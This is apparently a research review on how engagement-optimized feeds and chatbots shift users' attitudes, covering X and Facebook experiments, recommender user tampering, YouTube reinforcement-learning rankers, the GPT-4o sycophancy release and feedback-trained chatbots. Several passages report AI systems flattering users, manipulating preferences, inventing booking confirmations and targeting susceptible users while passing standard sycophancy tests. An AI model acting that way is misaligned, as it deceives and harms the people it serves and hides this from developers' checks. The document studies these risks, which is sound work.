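Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised an index of users' self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of their attitudes toward policies and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on engagement or attitudes.

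Three of the four groups gave similar political answers, and the exception was the group that used the chronological feed throughout. We would expect this if the ranked feed had already influenced its regular users and turning it off didn't undo the influence. If turning it off reversed the effect of turning it on, the attitude index should have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. It rose by 0.02, and with more than 3,700 people in the two groups compared, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of that size. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had expected some effect but not one that worked in only one direction.

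Turning the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization. A University of St.Gallen summary suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity does. This would help reconcile the results with those from Facebook, where much of the evidence concerns polarization. Polarization measures show whether the two sides are moving apart, but can miss a shift by both sides in the same direction. On X, the shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test this reliably.

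The researchers randomized which feed people used during the study, but people had chosen their original feed themselves, which weakens the comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics didn't change the results, but the groups may differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much control they want over what they see. If people who avoid the ranked feed are unusually susceptible to its influence, the algorithm might never have affected its regular users, and the asymmetry wouldn't show that its effects last.

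The effect of switching on the ranked feed doesn't have this problem, because the study randomly chose which chronological users switched. But the estimate comes from only about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer, and they were surveyed while still using their assigned feed. Nobody switched them back and surveyed them again a month later, so the result doesn't show durable belief change in the strict sense.

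### How a feed can have a lasting influence

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm influenced people partly by changing whom they follow. Their explanation has three steps:

1. The ranked feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. Among the first 100 posts in each participant's feeds, the ranked ones had almost five times as many likes on average. Political activists wrote 27% of them, compared with 22% in the chronological feed, while the share from news outlets fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and liberal ones from 32% to 33%.
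2. Some people follow the accounts they discover this way. Among users who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterward, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch.
3. A chronological feed contains posts from followed accounts, so the new accounts' posts keep arriving even after someone turns the algorithm off.

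To check the third step, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds at the end of the study. Those who had switched to the ranked feed had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who hadn't switched. There was no such difference before the study.

A feed can have a lasting influence by changing whom a user follows, an effect that persuasion experiments don't usually measure. The effect of reading a single argument may fade over the following weeks. But an account that someone follows can post new arguments every day, so it can maintain a change in opinion even if the effect of each post is small and brief. X's 2026 code includes the predicted probability that a user will follow a post's author, so the current algorithm directly rewards posts that are likely to gain their authors followers.

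The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed. They also didn't randomize whom people followed, so a post in the ranked feed might have changed someone's opinion first, and that person might then have followed its author because they agreed.

The mechanism also doesn't explain all of the null results from Facebook. It could explain why attitudes didn't change when Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed, because people kept the friends and pages they already had. But the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from those friends and pages, and attitudes still didn't change. The small amount of politics on Facebook may explain that result better. In the X experiment, by contrast, about half of the posts in the ranked feed were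 political.

### Removing hostility from the feed

Some experiments keep the platform's ranked feed but change particular kinds of posts in it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; a later version appeared in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

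During the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days, and it left their feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, it then moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a random group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. In a second experiment, it added flagged posts to people's feeds and raised exposure by 23%. The day after each experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder.

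Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the results are in the expected directions and similar in size. Stanford University (2025) compares the improvement to three years of change in the general population. That makes a two-point shift sound large, but nobody checked whether it lasted beyond a day. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, though those effects were gone by the final survey.

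The chronological feed on Facebook also reduced uncivil posts, but it didn't change how people felt about the other party. The size of the reduction may explain why this result differed from the one on X. Uncivil posts were about 3.2% of the Facebook participants' feeds, so a 43% cut removed about 1.4 percentage points. On X, the flagged posts made up 10.6% of the feed, and demoting them removed almost 10 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different definitions of hostility and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds had almost no politics.

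A much longer trial has since found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Two favored posts with qualities like compassion and reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans and the other with political posts that both sides were likely to find valuable. The fifth added news from credible sources.

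On average, the five new algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own party. The algorithms had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the one that added news did not significantly improve news knowledge. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

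The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing the feed on every device might have a larger effect. Stray and colleagues argue that even a small effect would be useful if it lasted as long as the new ranking did. They ran their final survey while the new rankings were still in place, so it doesn't show what would happen after the rankings ended.

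In these trials, the researchers chose in advance how the feed should change people's attitudes, so the trials are closer to directed persuasion than to ordinary engagement ranking, although the feed selected posts rather than making arguments. Even with a goal and software built to pursue it, the researchers shifted people's feelings by only a point or two.

Evidence from YouTube also points to small effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with recommendations designed to mimic a filter bubble, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The effects on polarization were limited. Stray and colleagues group this work with studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not apply to people using the real ones. The experiments also tested only short exposure, so they can't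 rule out the slower influence that Gauthier and colleagues describe.

### Was engagement the cause?

The experiment on X shows that the platform's algorithm changed opinions, but not that rewarding engagement was the reason. Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one changes many things at once. For example, it adds posts from unfamiliar accounts, which might lead people to follow new accounts even if the feed picked those posts by topic or at random. X's earlier ranking systems also contained hand-built rules for relevance. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to compare two ranked feeds that differed only in what they rewarded.

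*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on the combined effect of personalization and a reward for engagement. Together they increased polarization in the audience and led people to consume more ideologically extreme material. This is evidence that the ranking rule itself can matter. But the experiment doesn't show that rewarding engagement would have the same effect without personalization, and people can consume extreme material without coming to agree with it.

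Another possibility is that X's owner influenced the result. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the effects depend on the owner's preferences and that a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone. But they also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content long before Musk bought the company. Deliberate favoritism could have added to the algorithm's rightward tilt, but it isn't needed to explain it.

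The direction of the shift also depended on which posts were available and popular. X's algorithm promoted activists on both sides, but it promoted conservative content more overall. Rewarding engagement doesn't always make a feed more political. X's ranked feed had more political posts than its chronological feed, while Facebook's ranked feed had fewer in 2020. Facebook's ranking also included quality filters, so the two platforms differed in how they ranked posts as well as in their users.

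Ranking by engagement can show users more hostile posts even if hostility itself doesn't increase engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they flagged as hostile got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts as a whole got more than nonpolitical ones. About a third of the political posts in their participants' feeds were hostile, so an algorithm that learned only to show more politics would also show more hostile posts.

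If engagement were a good guide to how much a feed changes people's attitudes, the changes that affected engagement most should also have affected attitudes most. They didn't:

| Change to the feed | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: ranking replaced with newest first | Time down about 20% | None detected |
| Facebook: fewer posts from like-minded sources | No significant change in time | None detected |
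| X: ranking turned on | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X: ranking turned off | No significant change | None detected |
| X: fewer hostile posts | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X: five new rankings | Minutes per day: −0.37 on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit, +0.32 on X | Affective polarization down 0.027 standard deviations |

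These experiments used different platforms, measures and periods, so the table can't give a correlation. But it does show that a large change in use doesn't always change attitudes, and that attitudes can change when use barely does. The result for X in the last row also fits poorly with the idea that a platform has to accept polarization to keep people using it. Four of the five new rankings appeared to increase time on X, and all five estimates for polarization pointed toward a reduction. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

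### Influence without learning to persuade

The experiment on X is still the best evidence that an engagement-ranked feed changed opinions. Seven weeks with the ranked feed raised the share of people with a negative view of Zelensky by more than seven percentage points. If the same thing happened to even a fraction of X's users, the feed would have changed many people's opinions without anyone directing it to.

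But a feed can change opinions without having learned to persuade. Human activists wrote the posts, probably to change minds, and the algorithm spread them because it predicted that people would engage with them. If the most engaging posts that summer had come mainly from liberal activists, the same algorithm might have moved people to the left. If two posts made the same case and were equally likely to get likes and replies, a system that had learned to persuade would tend to pick the one that changed more minds.

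Nobody has tested whether the conservative posts that X's algorithm promoted were more persuasive than the ones it passed over. A test would show the two sets to random groups of people and compare how far each set changed opinions. In the studies that measured both engagement and persuasion, more engaging messages were generally no more persuasive per viewer. The shift on X could therefore have come entirely from people seeing more conservative posts and fewer from news outlets, even if the promoted posts were no more persuasive than the others.

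## Would a system rewarded for long-term engagement learn to change its users?

Most feeds rank items by how a user is likely to respond right away. A system trained to maximize engagement over weeks or months might do better by changing what its users like or believe, because some people are easier to keep engaged than others. This is the strongest theoretical argument that training on engagement can teach a system to influence people. In simulations, recommenders learn to change their users when this increases their reward. Viewing rose when YouTube tested recommenders that account for later engagement, but the published results don't measure whether users' preferences or beliefs changed.

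### Russell's argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument widely known in the book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that for an algorithm built to maximize clicks, a better solution than finding what users already like is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another, which describes the user's mind as the part of the environment that the algorithm learns to modify. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a talk in which Russell extended the argument to beliefs, which many small nudges a day would gradually alter.

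A system can get more clicks from a user whose preferences are predictable. Suppose someone wants cooking videos on half of all days and political videos on the other half, and the system cannot predict which day is which. It can get a click only about half the time. If the same person always wanted political videos, the system could get a click every time.

Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system would gain by making users more extreme. This gain may depend on the metric. In Barrie and colleagues' experiment, people's politics predicted their likes much better than their clicks, so a system rewarded for likes might gain much more from extreme users than one rewarded for clicks.

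The argument also requires a system that counts later engagement. A next-click ranker picks the item with the highest expected reward *r* now. A planner picks the item that leads to the highest expected total:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the next step, *r*₂ the reward at the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0, the planner becomes a next-click ranker. Engineers usually train planners by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to the rewards that follow them.

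### An example with two visits

Suppose a video site shows a user one video per visit (the numbers are invented). The user clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 20% of videos attacking a congestion charge. Being shown one attack video makes the user angry about the charge, and from then on they click on 50% of such videos.

| Shown at visit 1, then visit 2 | Clicks at visit 1 | Clicks at visit 2 | Total |
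|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cooking, attack | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Attack, cooking | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Attack, attack | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A next-click ranker shows cooking both times. A planner that counts both visits equally shows the attack first, even though the user likes it less, because losing 0.10 clicks at the first visit gains 0.20 at the second. If the planner instead multiplies clicks at the second visit by a γ below 0.5, the later gain is smaller than the loss, and the planner shows cooking too.

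A longer horizon, meaning that more future visits count, makes much smaller changes worthwhile. With ten later visits and no discounting, showing the attack video increases expected total clicks if it raises the later click rate from 30% to just over 31%.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze a similar case. Their imaginary user, Bob, dislikes conspiracy theories until the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points of reward at the first step and gains 100 at each later step, so influencing Bob produces a net gain from the third step on. This gain is possible because the system scores each response by Bob's preferences at that moment, which it has partly shaped.

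They also prove a general result for a simple class of models in which a user can change once, permanently. If the changed user yields more reward per step in the long run than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the user.

But planning further ahead can also remove a reason to influence users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later, so a system that plans ahead may avoid it where one that ranks only for the next click would show it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They find no horizon that is safe in general. Scoring everything by users' initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because the system would then ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

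### What simulated recommenders learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this kind of influence "user tampering". They distinguish a system that could learn user tampering from one that has learned to exploit it. A system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

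Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the system showed left-wing or right-wing users a post from the opposite side, they became more likely on average to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which seeing opposing views made people more polarized.

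The recommender learned a strategy with three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried different sources to find out which side the user was on.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, which got few clicks but polarized the user.
3. For the rest of the session, it mostly showed posts from the user's own side and collected the extra clicks.

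The recommender didn't do this to centrists, whose preferences it couldn't change, so it probably wasn't just showing everyone the same sequence. But a much cruder program earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with whichever had done best. Deliberate tampering therefore added little reward, although the cruder program also polarized some users by accident during its random stage.

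Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used another simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* to compare a next-item recommender with a planner. They measured user engagement and how well the chosen items suited both users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random. They also trained versions of both recommenders that earned extra reward for suiting those two sets of preferences.

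| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Fit with original preferences | Fit with preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next-item, adjusted reward | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planner, adjusted reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner got 31% more engagement than the next-item recommender, but it pushed users' preferences into one small region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The adjusted reward largely prevented this, but it reduced the planner's engagement by about 30%. A company would probably not accept that loss voluntarily, though losses in practice could be much smaller.

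The same paper proposes a way to check a recommender before releasing it. A model learns from past choices how users' preferences tend to change, then simulates how they would change under the new recommender. In the tests, it ranked the ordinary and adjusted planners correctly. The method relies on an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences, which is hard to verify outside a simulation.

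### Planning by accident

A company might get some of the effects of a planner without building one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that train only on immediate reward while a second process selects among them. The "shift" in the title is a change that a system causes in its own future data, such as by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to do this is hidden if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

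Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many copies at once, regularly replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often cooperated, although each one still trained only on immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over several rounds, so they were more likely to be kept and copied.

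In a simulated news site, the same selection process made users' interests change faster and further. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, worked in the game but not on the news site.

Companies select among next-click rankers in a similar way, by keeping whichever version gets the most engagement in a test. If a version happens to raise engagement by changing users, the company will tend to keep it without knowing why it did better. But because most tests are short, this selection mainly favors changes that raise engagement quickly.

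### YouTube's planning recommenders

The best-documented real systems of this kind come from YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that nominated videos for the homepage and the side panel. It was one of many nominators, and a separate model ranked the results. The nominating model gave each recommendation credit for the clicks and viewing that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours.

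The model learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Videos that those recommenders favored appear more often in the logs, so Chen and colleagues weighted each example by how likely the new model was to recommend the video, divided by how likely the old ones had been. They tested three changes on real users:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Vary recommendations at random and train on the results | +0.07% | Not reported |
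| Correct for what earlier recommenders had favored | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapt the correction to showing several videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains can't be added together, because each improvement became the baseline for the next test. More importantly for Russell's argument, both groups in each test had recommenders trained on the same reward, so the results don't show the effect of counting several hours of engagement in that reward.

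The correction also limited how well the model could plan. It adjusted for the recommendation but not for what the new model would show afterward, because the full adjustment was too noisy. In the congestion example, if the old recommender had usually followed an attack video with a cooking video, the logs would show a total of 0.50 clicks for starting with the attack. A model trained on those logs would learn to start with cooking and miss the sequence that gets more clicks. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several steps, which should make such sequences easier to find.

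A second YouTube experiment did compare planning with not planning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), Ie, Jain and colleagues replaced the homepage ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. For each video a user clicked on, the model added the video's engagement to the engagement expected from the user's next visit, discounted by the time between visits. The total covered a fixed number of days, which the paper doesn't give. In a three-week test on a small fraction of users, those with the planner had significantly more engagement time per session.

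That increase could have come from influence or from better videos. In a simulation by Ie and colleagues, planners recommended higher-quality items than a next-item ranker did, because good items led to longer sessions. Facebook's two-year experiment with weaker quality filters suggests that real users can also reward quality in the long run.

The YouTube experiment came close to directly testing Russell's argument. The two rankers had the same inputs and network structure, and differed mainly in whether they counted later engagement. Surveying both groups of users about their interests and opinions before and after would have shown whether planning changed them more than ordinary ranking did.

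### Could a real system learn this?

A recommender that optimizes engagement over a few hours has little time to benefit from changing a user's beliefs. It might learn that one video on a topic makes someone want more that evening, but probably not that changing their politics will keep them watching for years. Ie and colleagues note that very long horizons are often a problem for any reinforcement learning method. A company with better methods could optimize over longer horizons, so this limit applies to the systems tested and isn't a permanent safeguard.

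One recommendation also has a tiny effect on a person's later viewing compared with everything else that influences it. By the standard formula, detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 people in each group. At the time of the 2019 test, YouTube had about a billion users and 100 million videos, so it could have measured such an effect for a broad category of videos, but not for most individual ones. Noise was already a problem over 4 to 10 hours. When Chen and colleagues gave rare examples more weight in training, watch time fell by 0.52%, possibly because the model learned from recommendations that had done well by luck.

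The simulations can't show how much a system could learn to influence real users, because their designers decided in advance how much the simulated users could be influenced. Krueger and colleagues made interest in a topic rise every time the site showed it. Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing posts polarize people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their 2022 setup so that a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. The studies do show that a system trained with ordinary methods can learn to change users when doing so increases its reward, even if nobody programs the strategy.

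Finally, a feed can change people without any strategy. If the user in the congestion example had clicked on 35% of attack videos from the start, a next-click ranker would have shown one immediately and made the user just as angry. The next-item recommender in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation also moved users toward the same region as the planner, though less strongly. User tampering would require the algorithm's choices to have depended on how they would affect users, so the shift in opinion on X isn't evidence of it.

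### Which way would users move?

If Russell is right, a planner moves people toward whatever tastes and beliefs produce the most engagement. Those needn't be extreme. Some interests may produce more engagement simply because more content is available for them, so a site with a huge number of cooking videos might gain most by turning people into keen cooks.

The direction of change can also differ between users. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender moved left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. The users in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation all moved to the same place. Both systems were maximizing engagement, and the difference came from how the simulated users responded.

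A user's tastes can change without their beliefs changing. The user in the congestion example might click on more attack videos out of anger or curiosity and still support the charge. A planner would be rewarded for turning the user against the charge only if opponents kept watching more than supporters did. If supporters watched more, it would be rewarded for winning people over to the charge.

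## What do chatbots learn when they are trained on user engagement and approval?

Chatbots trained on engagement or approval have mostly learned to please people, often by agreeing with them. Agreement can also change beliefs, mainly by making people surer of what they already think, though some users have formed new false beliefs.

### Chai filters replies for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its own logs to make a chatbot more engaging:

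1. The researchers labeled each past reply by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking. In another, it counted if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.
2. A small reward model learned to predict the label from the recent conversation.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted engagement.

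Irvine and colleagues report conversations up to 70% longer and an increase of more than 30% in retention after 30 days. Those two figures don't describe the same chatbot. The version with the 30% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 17%, as a month-long comparison of three reward models shows:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
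|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that increased conversation length the most was the least effective at improving retention. Even a company that cares only about engagement therefore has to decide whether it wants longer conversations or better retention.

The labels cost almost nothing, and each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold larger reward model. Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top score to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted top scores had no clear effect on conversation length.

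Nobody measured users' beliefs, and a chat with a fictional character may contain few claims for users to believe. The filter's effect was limited because it could only pick among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. Picking from 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by another 14% but quadrupled the cost of running the chatbot. Training the chatbot itself on user feedback can change its writing much more.

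### OpenAI releases the version that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits.

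A modest change in the reward weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the candid answer gets a higher total, 0.72 compared with 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer gets 0.72 and the candid one 0.64, so training makes flattering answers more common.

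User behavior influenced the outcome a second time, when OpenAI chose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that engineers built many candidates and tested a handful on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company by then, so retention could shape ChatGPT in the same indirect way it shapes feeds.

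The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25, began withdrawing it three days later, and has since called the release the wrong decision. OpenAI says its testers found the model slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

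The episode is good evidence that approval and return visits can favor flattery. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have mattered. The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and these included the restored version.

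In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In its later account, it added that problems such as sycophancy could block a release even when user tests looked good. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

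In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o, which was more validating. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A goal for daily users creates pressure to release whichever version people return to most, though it doesn't require a company to reward flattery in training. These statements don't include the weights of the signals or a goal for what users should believe.

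### Learning which users to manipulate

OpenAI's thumbs-up data came from all kinds of users, and some people may reward responses that others would dislike. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when some users give high ratings to harmful answers. A second language model simulated the users and rated the chatbot's answers. Training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

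They tried this in four settings:

| What the simulated user wanted | What got good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful plan, such as using drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the plan |
| An opinion on a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |
| A flight or other booking, which then failed | No mention of the failure | To report a successful booking, or to discourage the trip |
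| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead |

In the first setting, the researchers also varied how many users were susceptible. They described some simulated users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

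Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped inventing confirmations but learned to talk users out of traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The first two settings reward a chatbot for supporting views or wishes that users already have. The other two reward it for changing users' minds. In one, a user comes to believe in a booking that doesn't exist, and in the other, an undecided user becomes willing. These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a chatbot, unlike the recommenders in Russell's argument, can learn to influence people for a reward without planning weeks ahead.

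The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic because its users reliably had a good experience after doing something harmful. They base their argument on the 2% result. If even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, and their messages contain something that identifies them, training could produce a chatbot that treats them differently.

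### Posts written for a simulated audience

Language models can also write posts for many readers at once. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen and Llama, learned to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each character read two versions of a message and picked one. The models then trained on the versions most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also learned to predict the reasons audience members gave.

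El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to detect false or misleading content. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task and model | How often the audience preferred the trained model | Misleading content before | Misleading content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
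| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test on 1,024 news articles. One example was a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 28.9%, even though they also became more popular with the audience. It fell by about 15% when Llama was trained only on the audience's choices.

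The split may have arisen because the audience saw the two posts but not the news article, so its choices couldn't directly reward or punish accuracy. Accuracy could then change in either direction, depending on which other features the audience liked and how each model produced them. The two models started with very different rates of disinformation but ended with similar ones, so their starting points may explain part of the split. El and Zou ran the detector three times with similar results, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

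In the elections task, both statements promoted the same candidate, so a "vote" meant that a character preferred one wording. No one measured whether the characters changed their political views. Likewise, "engagement" on social media meant choosing one of two posts, which differs from stopping to click on a post or share it.

El and Zou checked the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches 56.2% of the time, very close to the simulated figure. That supports using a simulated audience to predict which of two product descriptions people will prefer. But the social media and election results have not been checked this way, and one language model playing 20 characters probably gives less varied responses than 20 real people would.

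### Agreement makes people surer and brings them back

Experiments with real people test how an agreeable chatbot affects its users' beliefs, which the training studies leave open. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first showed that agreeableness is common. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong in a personal conflict, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

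In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what a random half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, but 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions. In the other two experiments, where people read a reply about an imagined conflict, endorsement strengthened their belief that they were in the right by 43% and 62%.

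This is the clearest case so far of engagement and belief change increasing together. A developer who chose between these two chatbots by users' intention to return would choose the one that made people more convinced they were right. But Cheng and colleagues measured whether users said they would return, not whether they did, and took all their measurements right after the conversation. The averages also don't show whether the people whose conviction rose most were the ones who wanted to come back.

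Another weakness of the comparison is that the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so some of the gap could come from criticism lowering people's conviction instead of agreement raising it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

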